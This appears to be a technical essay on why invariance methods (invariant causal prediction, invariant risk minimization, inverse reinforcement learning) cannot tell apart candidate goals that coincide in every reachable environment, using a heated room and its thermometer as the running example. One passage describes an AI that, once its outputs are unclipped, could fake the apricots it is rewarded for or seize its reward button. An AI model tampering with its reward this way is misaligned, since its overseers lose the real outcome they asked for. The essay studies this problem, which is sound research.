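# Candidate goals that no feasible intervention can separate

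## Goals, environments and what it means for two targets to coincide

People who study behaviour often want to know what an agent is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine, and often it cannot say, or nobody has reason to trust its answer. A common method is to change the agent's surroundings and see which outcome it keeps bringing about. For example, if a mouse runs to the left-hand corner, where the cheese is, moving the cheese to the right separates the two possible goals. If the mouse then runs right, it is probably after the cheese rather than the corner. But some outcomes occur together in every situation an observer can find or arrange, and watching the agent for longer does not show which of them it pursues.

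An agent keeps a room warm by controlling a heater, and through the winter the thermometer on the wall stays close to 21 degrees. The agent's goal may be to keep the room temperature at 21, or it may equally be to keep the thermometer reading at 21. While the thermometer works and nobody interferes with it, the agent would use the heater identically under either goal.

A *target* is a feature of the world that an agent might be trying to bring about or keep at some value, such as room temperature or a thermometer reading. A *candidate goal* is a target that someone has proposed as what the agent is pursuing. An *environment* is one setting, natural or arranged, in which an observer sees the agent choose, such as a mild day, a cold day, or a cold day with the window open. The *tester* is the person who looks for informative environments.

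### A causal model of the room

The usual formal tool here is the structural causal model. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definition, in which each variable inside the model has an equation that gives its value as a function of other variables and outside randomness. The room needs four variables: the weather, the heater setting, the room temperature and the thermometer reading. The weather comes from outside, and the agent sets the heater. The room temperature depends on both, and the reading depends on the room temperature plus a small instrument error. In the model's graph, arrows run from weather and heater to temperature, and from temperature to reading. The last arrow runs only one way because warming the room raises the reading, but warming the thermometer's bulb with a thumb does not warm the room.

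An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention replaces an equation with a constant, as when the tester glues the needle at 21. A soft intervention replaces it with a different function, as when the tester recalibrates the thermometer to read three degrees too high. After either change, the equation for the room temperature still holds, so the same heater setting on the same day gives the same warmth. An environment is the model with the equations and outside conditions that hold in a particular setting. A cold day changes an outside condition, the weather, while an open window changes the equation that determines the room temperature from the weather and the heater.

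Only some relations stay the same under such changes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention in the model that does not act on the variable itself. The thermometer reading has one direct cause in the model, the room temperature, so a room at 21 degrees goes with a reading of about 21 in a blizzard, with the window open, or with the heater broken. The relation between the weather and the reading, however, changes from one environment to the next. The reading follows the weather closely when the heater is off, but hardly moves when the heater is in steady use.

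Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the step from causes to stability back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The newer idea is to infer causes from stability. Peters and colleagues do this with invariant causal prediction (ICP), which accepts every set of predictors that passes a test of stability and reports only the predictors common to all accepted sets. Bühlmann states that, for this inference to work, an environment must not act directly on the response or change the mechanism that produces it, and ideally it should shift the predictors. An environment that shifts nothing is uninformative, and Peters and colleagues note that when all environments are identical, many different sets of predictors can pass the test.

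### From causes of behaviour to goals

Looking for the stable causes of an agent's action identifies what triggers the behaviour, but not necessarily its goal. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) deals with systems that learn to drive by copying an expert, and separates the information that influences the expert's actions from "nuisance variables" such as a light on the dashboard. A copy that relies on the light can match the recorded driving well and then fail on the road, where its own actions determine what it meets next. Separating true triggers from such correlates is useful, but the same trigger can be compatible with different goals. Suppose the agent controlling the room's temperature is a caretaker who works from the next room and sees only the dial. The reading then directly causes every flick of the switch, whether the caretaker wants a warm room or a needle at 21.

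Evidence about a system's goal comes from how it responds when the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects, and they propose such adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. A firm would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change shape for a wider pipe. In their example, a mouse on icy ground moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, it starts to choose left.

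An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the finished thermostat keeps switching as before. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. The agent in the running example should be something that can adapt by itself, such as the caretaker or a controller that learns.

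An outcome can also explain why an agent chose an action only if some other available action would have led to a different outcome. If the sun will warm a room to 21 degrees with the heater off, wanting the room at 21 degrees is no reason to switch the heater on. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by comparing the effects of the agent's policy with those of alternative policies the agent could have followed.

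So the predictors to use are the effects of each available option on target 1 and on target 2, and the response is the agent's choice. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a rule that links them. For a single decision, an agent that pursues a utility function $U$ over the target's values takes option $a$ in environment $e$ with probability

$$P(a \mid e) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, e])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', e])}$$

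where $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Their score for goal-directedness is the gain in predictive accuracy of the best such rule over random guessing. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The target enters the formula only through the expected utility of each option. A target that the agent's decision cannot affect, such as the weather, therefore gets a score of zero, however closely it tracks what the agent does.

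The invariance idea extends to goals if we require one rule to hold in every environment. The effects on the true target should then predict choice in the same way on cold days, on mild days and with the window open. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) take a related approach in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. They treat the differences between expert demonstrators as interventions, and look for features of a step whose relation to the label "expert-level step" stays the same across demonstrators. They want a reward function that still trains good behaviour after the dynamics change, and their response variable is a label on each step, whereas the formula above uses a choice between options. Both versions assume that the goal stays fixed while the surroundings vary, which is false for a caretaker who likes the room cooler in July.

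*Final models* (Compagno, 2023) uses the example of a heated room, which is simple enough to check by hand. Weather is bad (0) or good (1) and heating is off (0) or on (1). The temperature is the sum of the two, so 0 is cold, 1 warm and 2 hot. The electricity bill is 1 if the heating is on and 0 otherwise. The table below lists the four possible states and marks which of them fit each of three goals. The thermometer columns are an addition to his example.

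| Weather | Heating | Temperature | Reading | Bill | Fits "temperature 1" | Fits "reading 1" | Fits "bill 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | no | no | no |

An agent that aims for a warm room heats only in bad weather, so weather and heating become statistically dependent even though neither causes the other. An agent that cares only about the bill does the same thing whatever the weather. A record of weather and heating is therefore enough to tell these two agents apart, and Compagno needs no experiment. The same record can't distinguish an agent that aims for a certain room temperature from one that aims for a certain temperature reading, because both make the same heating choices in the same weather.

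### When two candidates are tied

An environment is *reachable* if the tester can bring it about or observe it with the means available. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of reachable environments and $A(e)$ for the options open to the agent in environment $e$. For a target $X$, let $X(e,a)$ be the distribution of values that $X$ would have if the agent took option $a$ in $e$. Two candidates $X$ and $Y$ are *tied* over $\mathcal{E}$ when

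$$X(e,a) = Y(e,a) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E} \text{ and every } a \in A(e).$$

An environment in which the equation fails for at least one option is a *separating environment*. Some invented numbers for the room show the difference:

| Environment | Option | Room temperature | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | heater off | 15 | 15 |
| Cold day | heater on | 21 | 21 |
| Cold day, window open | heater off | 9 | 9 |
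| Cold day, window open | heater on | 15 | 15 |
| Cold day, lamp beside the thermometer | all off | 15 | 15 |
| Cold day, lamp beside the thermometer | heater on | 21 | 21 |
| Cold day, lamp beside the thermometer | lamp on | 15 | 21 |

Only the environment with the lamp separates the candidate goals, so a tester without a lamp, or something else that has the same effect, cannot tell them apart.

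In this definition, the "effect" of an option is the value that results, not the change from doing nothing. In Compagno's bill example, switching on the heating raises both the temperature and the bill by exactly one unit in every weather, so the changes always match. But the resulting values differ whenever the weather is good, and the agent then behaves differently depending on which one it targets. The definition also compares whole distributions, because averages can hide a difference. For example, if a thermometer is right on average but jumps two degrees either way, an agent that wants a value between 20 and 22 has a different chance of success when it targets the reading than when it targets the temperature.

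A separating environment makes evidence possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both the heater and the lamp are available, an agent that pursues the thermometer reading can reach 21 degrees with either, and may well use the heater. The test is better if the tester cuts the heater's power but leaves the lamp available. An agent that pursues the reading then has a reason to switch the lamp on, while an agent that pursues the room temperature has none, apart from the little heat the lamp gives off. The agent must also know what its options do. If the tester secretly recalibrates the thermometer, a caretaker that wants a warm room will follow the wrong reading for a while, and this behaviour reveals more about the caretaker's beliefs than about its goal. Kenton and colleagues impose the same requirement when they let their mouse learn about the moved cheese through repeated trials.

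A tie requires more than agreement along the path the agent took. Suppose the lamp stood in the room all winter and the caretaker never touched it. Temperature and reading agree in every entry of the log, but they are not tied, because using the lamp would have made them differ. If the lamp was the easier way to move the needle, the caretaker's leaving it alone is evidence against the reading as the goal. Work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has exact results on this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in one fixed environment, rewards consistent with the optimal behaviour can differ on events that have probability zero under that behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find that, for agents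 that always act optimally, the reward in unvisited states can vary greatly but not arbitrarily. It cannot be so high that the agent would have done better by leaving its usual path, and the unused lamp gives the same kind of information about the caretaker's goal.

High correlation is weaker still. It depends on how often each kind of day occurs, while a tie requires that no separating environment be within reach. If direct sun falls on the thermometer one afternoon a year, temperature and reading may correlate at 0.99 or better, but a tester can wait for that afternoon. Compagno describes a similar case in which a person opens a window, which lets in fresh air and cools the room. The two effects are hard to separate with winter data. He proposes collecting data from many rooms in different seasons, which works because opening a window in August freshens the air without cooling the room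 much.

Other candidates differ only in notation. Rewriting the room temperature in Fahrenheit, for example, changes the numbers but not the goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment definable on the same states. They prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, always gives an equivalent reward. They call this ambiguity representational and distinguish it from experimental ambiguity, which more informative experiments could remove. The score that MacDermott and colleagues propose is also the same for $U$ and for $aU + b$. This holds even for negative $a$, because a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that reliably finds it.

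A less obvious change of notation is potential shaping. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Over a whole run the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, so it cannot change which course of action is best from there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, without further assumptions, expert behaviour in a fixed environment therefore determines a reward only up to a potential of this kind, however rich the data.

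Celsius and Fahrenheit figures for the same air correspond in every environment, including those a tester cannot produce. A thermometer's reading can differ from the room's temperature, and calling the two tied means only that they match in every environment the tester can produce. Both targets should be put on one scale before asking whether they are tied. For example, a Fahrenheit thermometer's reading can be tied with a room temperature in Celsius after conversion.

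### Reachable sets and equivalence classes

Whether two targets are tied depends on the set $\mathcal{E}$. For a given $\mathcal{E}$, being tied is an equivalence relation, because two targets are tied when their functions of environment and option are equal. If $X$ is tied with $Y$ and $Y$ with $Z$, then $X$ is tied with $Z$. Every target on the tester's list therefore belongs to exactly one class of tied targets.

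The room example has four candidate targets, all converted to degrees: the room temperature, the temperature at the thermometer's bulb, the voltage in its sensor, and the reading on its display. If the tester can only wait for the weather to change, all four fall in one class. The lamp separates the room temperature from the other three. Unplugging the display from the sensor separates the reading as well, because the heater then changes the voltage but not the display. Bulb temperature and voltage remain in one class until the tester can feed a current directly into the sensor.

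Adding environments can split a class of tied candidates but can never merge two classes. If $\mathcal{E}$ is part of a larger set $\mathcal{E}'$, candidates that agree in every environment of $\mathcal{E}'$ also agree in every environment of $\mathcal{E}$. Skalse and colleagues use the same structure for reward functions. They group rewards that would produce the same data, and compare two data sources by checking whether one grouping refines the other. If neither grouping refines the other, using both sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. They add that most data sources seem to leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, and suggest data from several environments as a remedy.

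How much the remedy helps depends on what the tester can change. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps another square $y$, which lies on a shortest path, is mildly rewarding too. The agent's behavior in this maze fits both possibilities. A second maze, with the walls rearranged, shows that $y$ is also rewarding, and a third shows that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4. Each experiment shrinks the set of rewards consistent with the behavior seen so far. If the tester could impose any transitions between $d$ states, and the agent were not indifferent to everything, the number of experiments needed to find every state's reward to within $\varepsilon$, up to notation, would grow only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. The tester first finds the best and worst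 states, then offers the agent a choice between each other state for certain and a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the agent switches.

In the room, that tester would offer the agent a choice between a warm room with a low reading and a cold room with a high one. A restricted tester can at best try every environment on a limited list, and Amin and Singh regard this as the realistic case. To find out whether the agent values the room temperature for itself or only for what follows from it, Kenton and colleagues would make the reading independent of the temperature and see whether the agent still responds to changes in how the temperature behaves. Their proof that this procedure recovers an agent's objectives correctly relies on a related assumption, that such an intervention is available for every variable in the model. This rules out ties between distinct variables.

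An agent can sometimes change things that its tester cannot. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, describes a machine that should put an apricot on a plate and gets a reward signal when a human observer sees one there. While the machine can do little, the signal and the apricot coincide. With more options, it could make easily produced fake apricots or take control of the reward button. In the page's toy version, which nobody had tested when the page was written, the designers clip the machine's outputs to a narrow range during training, so some features of the environment never vary. Once the clipping stops, those features begin to vary, and the machine can obtain reward without an apricot. Likewise, the caretaker may discover that a warm hand on the bulb moves the needle faster than the radiator does, while the tester has only been able to vary the weather.

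A theorem by Skalse and colleagues suggests how little the tester may be able to learn from the data about such an evening. It concerns any reward and any two sets of dynamics, one for the tester's environment and one for a new environment. There is always a second reward that gives every action the same expected reward as the first in the tester's environment, and that can be chosen to give any expected values in the new environment to actions whose consequences differ there. The proof requires that rewards be allowed to depend on the state in which a step ends, as a reward for the needle reaching 21 and a reward for the room reaching 21 both do.

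## Why invariance methods cannot choose between coinciding targets

An invariance method uses only the data the tester has collected. If two targets have the same values everywhere in those data, any test the method runs on them gives the same result for both targets.

### The symmetry result

Let $X$ and $Y$ be tied candidates, such as the room temperature and the thermometer reading. The tester keeps a table with one row for each choice the agent faces. Column $x$ holds the effects of the options on $X$, column $y$ their effects on $Y$, column $z$ any other predictors, such as the electricity bill, and column $r$ the agent's response. Because the candidates are tied, $x$ and $y$ are equal in every row. Swapping them gives back the same table:

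$$(x, y, z, r) = (y, x, z, r) \quad \text{in every row.}$$

An invariance test takes a set $S$ of predictors and checks whether the response, given those predictors, has the same distribution in all environments. Suppose $S$ contains $x$ but not $y$, and let $S'$ be the same set with $y$ in place of $x$. The two sets hold the same numbers in every row, so

$$P^e(r \mid S) = P^e(r \mid S') \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E},$$

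where $P^e$ is the distribution of the data in environment $e$. If the left-hand side is the same in all environments, so is the right-hand side, and vice versa. $S$ therefore passes the test exactly when $S'$ does. Even on a small sample the two p-values agree, because the test receives identical numbers.

The proof holds even if the agent's rule is nonlinear or changes between environments. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (Mey and Castro, 2024) lets the weights on the predictors differ completely between environments and uses changes in the rule as evidence about causes. Such changes do not help separate tied targets, because the tester can swap the targets' two columns within each environment separately.

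The same reasoning limits every other method that relies on these data. Suppose an agent pursues $X$, and a method returns $X$ as the agent's goal with probability $q$. An agent that pursued $Y$ by the same rule would produce data with the same distribution, because each option has the same expected utility under either goal. The method would then wrongly return $X$ with probability $q$. So if the method returns a wrong goal with probability at most $\alpha$ whatever the agent's goal is, $q$ cannot exceed $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it returns the true goal at most one time in twenty, however many observations the tester collects.

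### Invariant causal prediction, step by step

Peters and colleagues present ICP mainly for linear models with a numerical response, so let the response be a score for each option. The score is the amount the caretaker would pay to have the option or, if the option is unwelcome, minus the amount the caretaker would need to be paid to accept it. Suppose the caretaker cares only about the room, and the score is twice the room temperature in degrees above 15, plus some noise. The tester has three predictors (room temperature, reading and bill) and three environments (a cold day, a mild day, and a cold day with the window open).

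ICP begins with one hypothesis for each set of predictors, including the empty set. The hypothesis for $S$ is that the score in every environment equals a weighted sum of the predictors in $S$ plus noise. The weights and the noise distribution must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the predictors in $S$.

The method then tests each hypothesis at level $\alpha$, so it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$. Peters and colleagues offer two tests. One fits a regression to all environments except $e$, predicts the scores in $e$, and rejects the set if the errors are too large. It repeats this for each environment, at level $\alpha$ divided by the number of environments. The other, faster test fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

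With three predictors there are eight sets to test. Given enough data, the results in the room would be as follows.

| Set of predictors | Passes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | average scores differ between cold and mild days |
| bill | no | the same bill goes with a colder room when the window is open |
| room | yes | the true rule |
| reading | yes | same numbers as the room temperature |
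| room, reading | yes | any weights that add up to 2 will do |
| room, bill | yes | the bill gets weight 0 |
| reading, bill | yes | the bill gets weight 0 |
| room, reading, bill | yes | the bill gets weight 0 |

Finally, ICP takes the intersection of the sets that passed. The set with only the room temperature and the set with only the reading have no member in common, so the intersection is empty and ICP returns no variables. Peters and colleagues point out that a program can stop once it has accepted two sets with no common member, because no further set can add a member to the intersection.

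Their guarantee concerns the true set of causes $S^*$ and the output $\hat S$:

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because the test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it does, $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, so the output can't contain anything outside $S^*$. An empty output never breaks the guarantee, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Bühlmann notes that the guarantee holds even if the environments do not disturb the system, and that users of ICP need not work out beforehand which causes the data can identify.

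In a tie, the guarantee requires the output to be empty. Peters and colleagues prove the guarantee for any set that satisfies their invariance assumption, whether or not its members are the direct causes. The room temperature alone satisfies the assumption, and so does the reading alone. The output must therefore lie within each set with high probability, and only the empty set lies within both.

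In *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, Li and Goeman (2026) restate ICP with a p-value for each variable, equal to the largest p-value of any set that omits it. ICP then reports the variables whose p-values are at most $\alpha$. Every set that omits the room temperature has a counterpart that omits the reading and has the same p-value, so the two variables always get the same p-value, and ICP reports both or neither at any $\alpha$.

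Li and Goeman also try a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of false entries in the output instead of the chance of any false entry. In one simulated dataset with eight true causes, ICP found one, while their procedure returned several longer lists, including one with seven variables, five of them correct. The weaker guarantee can help find real causes when the data are weak, but the procedure would still have to list both tied targets or neither. If only one of them is the goal, a list with both contains a false entry, so it needs at least eighteen other correct entries to keep the false share to 5 per cent.

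ICP can still find other goals when two candidates tie. If the caretaker also cares about the bill, every set that passes contains the bill, along with the room temperature, the reading or both. The intersection of these sets is the bill alone, so ICP correctly identifies the bill as a goal.

The output can also be empty without a tie. Peters and colleagues give a case in which the response is the sum of two predictors that partly cancel, and the experimenter sets each in turn to its average value. The response has the same distribution in all three environments, so the method accepts even the empty set. Setting the predictors to other values would solve this problem, but it would not break a tie. The tester can tell the two cases apart from the list of accepted sets, which can also be used to find "defining sets", the smallest sets that must contain a true cause.

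Another response, from Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022) in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, is to combine the accepted sets differently. They call the empty output "non-informative" and take the union of the accepted sets that contain no smaller accepted set. In the room example, this union contains both the temperature and the reading. They prove that the union contains only direct or indirect causes of the response, but the proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that every statistical independence in the data follows from the arrows in the causal graph. A tie violates this assumption because the score doesn't depend on the weather given the reading, even though the arrows run from weather to room temperature to score and bypass the reading. The union would therefore wrongly list the reading as a cause of the caretaker's score.

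### Invariant risk minimization and the choice of weights

ICP needs a list of meaningful predictors, but an image has thousands of pixels, none of which is a plausible cause by itself. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes learning the features as well. In its example, a program must tell cows from camels after training on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. If 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90 per cent in another's, the link between grass and cows varies, so the program should ignore it.

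Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the data and a predictor $w$ on top of it such that the same $w$ is optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty that grows as the predictor moves away from the optimum in any environment.

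A small model from their paper illustrates how this works when the variables differ. A cause $C$ produces a response $R$, which produces an effect $D$, and each step adds noise. The noise in the cause and the response has variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Regressing $R$ on $C$ alone gives $C$ a weight of 1 in both environments. Regressing $R$ on $D$ alone gives $D$ a weight of 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. With both predictors, the weight on $C$ goes from 0.09 to 0.05, and the weight on $D$ from 0.91 to 0.95. Ordinary training on the pooled data would rely mostly on $D$, because it predicts well. IRM instead uses $C$, because its weight as the only predictor is the same in both environments.

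A tied reading has no such instability. Suppose a learned predictor scores an option as $w_1$ times its effect on the room plus $w_2$ times its effect on the reading. Since $x = y$ in all the data, its error in environment $e$ is

$$R^e(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - w_1 x - w_2 y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - (w_1 + w_2)x)^2\big].$$

The data determine only the sum of the weights, $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The weights $(2,0)$ describe a caretaker who wants a warm room, $(0,2)$ one who wants a high reading, and $(1,1)$ one who wants both equally. All three pairs are optimal in every environment and have the same error, so IRM's objective is the same for each. It is also the same for $(5,-3)$, which describes a caretaker who likes warm rooms and dislikes high readings.

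A program still has to return one pair of weights. Many programs add a regularizer, a term that penalises large weights. If it penalises $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ very slightly, the program returns $(1,1)$, where this sum is 2, rather than $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$, where it is 4. The pseudo-inverse, which Mey and Castro use in their regressions, gives the same pair. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ also ends there, because both weights receive the same update at every step. Starting from $(0.5, -0.5)$, it preserves the difference of 1 between the weights and ends at $(1.5, 0.5)$. A penalty on $|w_1| + |w_2|$ does not favour any of the three pairs, since the total is 2 for each.

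The caretaker can now either turn on the heater or warm the sensor. Turning on the heater brings both the room and the reading to 3 degrees above the baseline of 15. Warming the sensor brings the reading to 5 degrees above the baseline but leaves the room at the baseline.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Score of "heater" | Score of "warm the sensor" | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$ | 6 | 0 | heater |
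| $(0, 2)$ | 6 | 10 | warm the sensor |
| $(1, 1)$ | 6 | 5 | heater |

All three predictors agree about the heater, which resembles earlier cases, but disagree about the sensor. A program that picked $(1,1)$ would predict the heater over the sensor by 6 to 5. That prediction would come from the regularizer, because $(1,1)$ fits the data no better than the other pairs do.

The prediction even depends on the units. Suppose the tester leaves the room temperature in Celsius but records the reading in Fahrenheit degrees above the same baseline, which makes each reading 1.8 times as large. To fit the data, the weights must now satisfy $w_1 + 1.8\,w_2 = 2$, and the smallest weights that do so are about 0.47 for the room and 0.85 for the reading. The heater still scores 6, but warming the sensor now scores $0.85 \times 9$, or about 7.6. Changing the units therefore reverses the prediction, even though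 the caretaker, the data and the tie-breaking rule stay the same. Other preferences for simple answers also need a justification from outside the data.

Bühlmann describes causal weights as those that minimise the worst error over a large class of environments, most of which nobody has observed. In the room, all pairs of weights that add up to 2 have the same worst error over the reachable environments. If the class also includes environments in which the sensor is warm and the room is not, their worst errors differ. When the caretaker wants a warm room, the pair $(1,1)$ is off by 5 for a sensor 5 degrees too warm and by 50 for one 50 degrees too warm, while $(2,0)$ is correct up to the noise. Only the causal weights minimise the worst error over the larger class, but the tester has no data from the environments that distinguish them from the other pairs.

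### Near-ties and the number of observations

Real thermometers have some error. Suppose the reading is $y = x + d$, where $x$ is the room temperature and the offset $d$ is independent of $x$ and varies between occasions with standard deviation $s$. The tester records $d$, and the caretaker knows $d$ before choosing, since otherwise $d$ could not affect the choice.

Write the response as

$$r = w_1 x + w_2 y + \varepsilon = (w_1 + w_2)\,x + w_2\,d + \varepsilon,$$

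where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the weights now add up to 1, so that $w_2 = 0$ if the caretaker cares about the room and $w_2 = 1$ if the caretaker cares about the reading. Only the term $w_2 d$ distinguishes these cases. With $n$ observations, a regression estimates $w_2$ with a standard error of about $1/(s\sqrt n)$. For the two possible values to lie three standard errors apart, $3/(s\sqrt n)$ must equal 1, which gives

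$$n = \frac{9}{s^2}.$$

| Standard deviation of the offset, $s$ | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 90,000 |
| 0.001 | 9,000,000 |
| 0 | no finite number |

If the weights add up to 2, as in the earlier example, the tester needs a quarter as many observations. In either case, making the offset ten times more variable helps as much as collecting a hundred times more data. A tester who can recalibrate the thermometer by a few degrees, and tell the caretaker, needs only a handful of observations.

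ICP can require far more data than this regression, because it rejects the reading only if the relation between reading and response changes between environments. Suppose the caretaker cares about the room, and the room temperature has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, while the offset behaves the same in both. A regression of the response on the reading has slope $v/(v+s^2)$, or roughly $1 - s^2/v$, where $v$ is the variance of the room temperature. The slopes therefore differ by about $0.75\,s^2$. With $n$ observations in each environment, the standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{1.25/n}$. For the difference to equal three standard errors, each environment needs about $20/s^4$ observations, or 200,000 at $s = 0.1$, compared with 900 for the regression. The regression needs fewer because it assumes that nothing unobserved links the offset to the response, an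 assumption ICP does not use to reject a set.

In practice, a near-tie often looks like a tie. Li and Goeman report that ICP may find few causes or none when the true causes are highly correlated with other predictors.

### What the identification theorems require

Several theorems state conditions under which a method recovers the true causes. None of them contradicts the symmetry result, because a tie always violates at least one of each theorem's conditions.

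Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the direct causes in a linear model with Gaussian noise if the experimenter intervenes on each predictor alone in a separate environment. The intervention may set the predictor to a constant other than its usual average, or change its noise. In the room, the experimenter would move the reading while leaving the room temperature to follow its usual course. This would create a separating environment, which the tester does not have in a tie. The theorem also allows a single environment that multiplies the noise of every predictor by its own random factor, but this does not help if the reading has no noise of its own to multiply.

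In some causal graphs, a single intervention is enough to identify the true causes. If the caretaker cares about the room, opening the window could be that intervention, since it acts on the only true cause. But Peters and colleagues prove this result only "with probability one", for models whose non-zero parameters come from a continuous distribution. Given enough data, the result would cover a thermometer with a little error, but not one with exactly zero error.

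Mey and Castro explicitly require that, in at least one environment, every predictor have a noise term with positive variance, so that each adds some information that the others lack. Bühlmann assumes for a similar reason that the predictors have a positive definite covariance matrix, meaning that no weighted combination of them is constant. A tie violates this assumption because the difference between the reading and the room temperature is always zero. Theorems can reasonably set aside such cases as exceptional when the parameters arise randomly in nature, but makers of thermometers and other measuring instruments try to make the error zero.

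For IRM, the main condition is on the variety of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues require more than $d - r + d/r$ of them for $d$ predictors and a representation of rank $r$. With two predictors and rank 1, this comes to more than three. They also require that for every non-zero vector $v$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^e X^{e\top}\big]\,v - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e \varepsilon^e\big],$$

taken over all the environments, span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Here $X^e$ contains the predictors and $\varepsilon^e$ the noise in the response. If the only predictors are a tied room temperature and reading, take $v = (1,-1)$. The first term is then zero because the two predictors cancel, and the second is zero because the noise is independent of the room temperature. The span has dimension 0 in any number of environments, so the condition fails for both rank 1 and rank 2. A thousand different winter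 days would satisfy the required number of environments and still fail the other condition.

The number of environments matters even without a tie. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model with "invariant" features, whose relation to a label is fixed, and "environmental" features, whose relation to it varies. They prove that in the linear case the best solution to IRM uses only invariant features if and only if there are more environments than environmental features. In a simulation with three invariant and six environmental features, the invariant ones allowed 71.9 per cent accuracy and the environmental ones 99.8 per cent. With fewer than seven environments, IRM usually relied on the environmental features, and it failed badly when the researchers reversed those features' relation to the label. It did much better with seven or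 more environments.

By this count, two environments should be enough to rule out a single misleading thermometer, but a tied reading violates two other assumptions. The theorem assumes that no environment's average for the environmental features is a weighted average of the others, where weights can be negative but must add up to 1. A tied reading relates to the choice in the same way everywhere, so every environment has the same average. The model also assumes that the two groups of features vary independently once the label is known, but a tied reading always equals the room temperature.

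With nonlinear features, adding training environments may not help, even if they are varied. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on all but a tiny share of the training data and relies on environmental features almost everywhere else. If those features are misleading there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97 per cent of the time. They conclude that the training environments must roughly cover the range of environments in which people will use the predictor. When two targets coincide, the training environments do not include any that would separate them.

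### When the tester must also find the variables

So far the tester has had one column for the room temperature and another for the reading. A tester with only a video of the room would first have to find these variables in the images. Researchers call this problem causal representation learning, and they call the variables behind the measurements latent variables. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), one must determine which latent variables the observations distinguish before asking which of them causes another. Changes across environments can help answer both questions, provided the model limits what may change.

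Many of the results require an intervention on each latent variable. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), a review, reports a proof that the causal graph cannot be recovered without at least one such intervention per variable. It also describes methods that recover each variable separately if each undergoes a perfect intervention, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Some methods that assume less about the model's form need two perfect interventions per variable. Gluing the needle in place would be a perfect intervention on the reading, and would separate the reading from the quantity it normally tracks.

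*Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) proves a related result for linear systems in which the measurements mix the latent variables in an unknown way. The interventions must target all but one of the variables, and in some graphs all of them. If they leave out two, a continuous family of models reproduces the distribution of the data in every environment. The line of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ is a small example.

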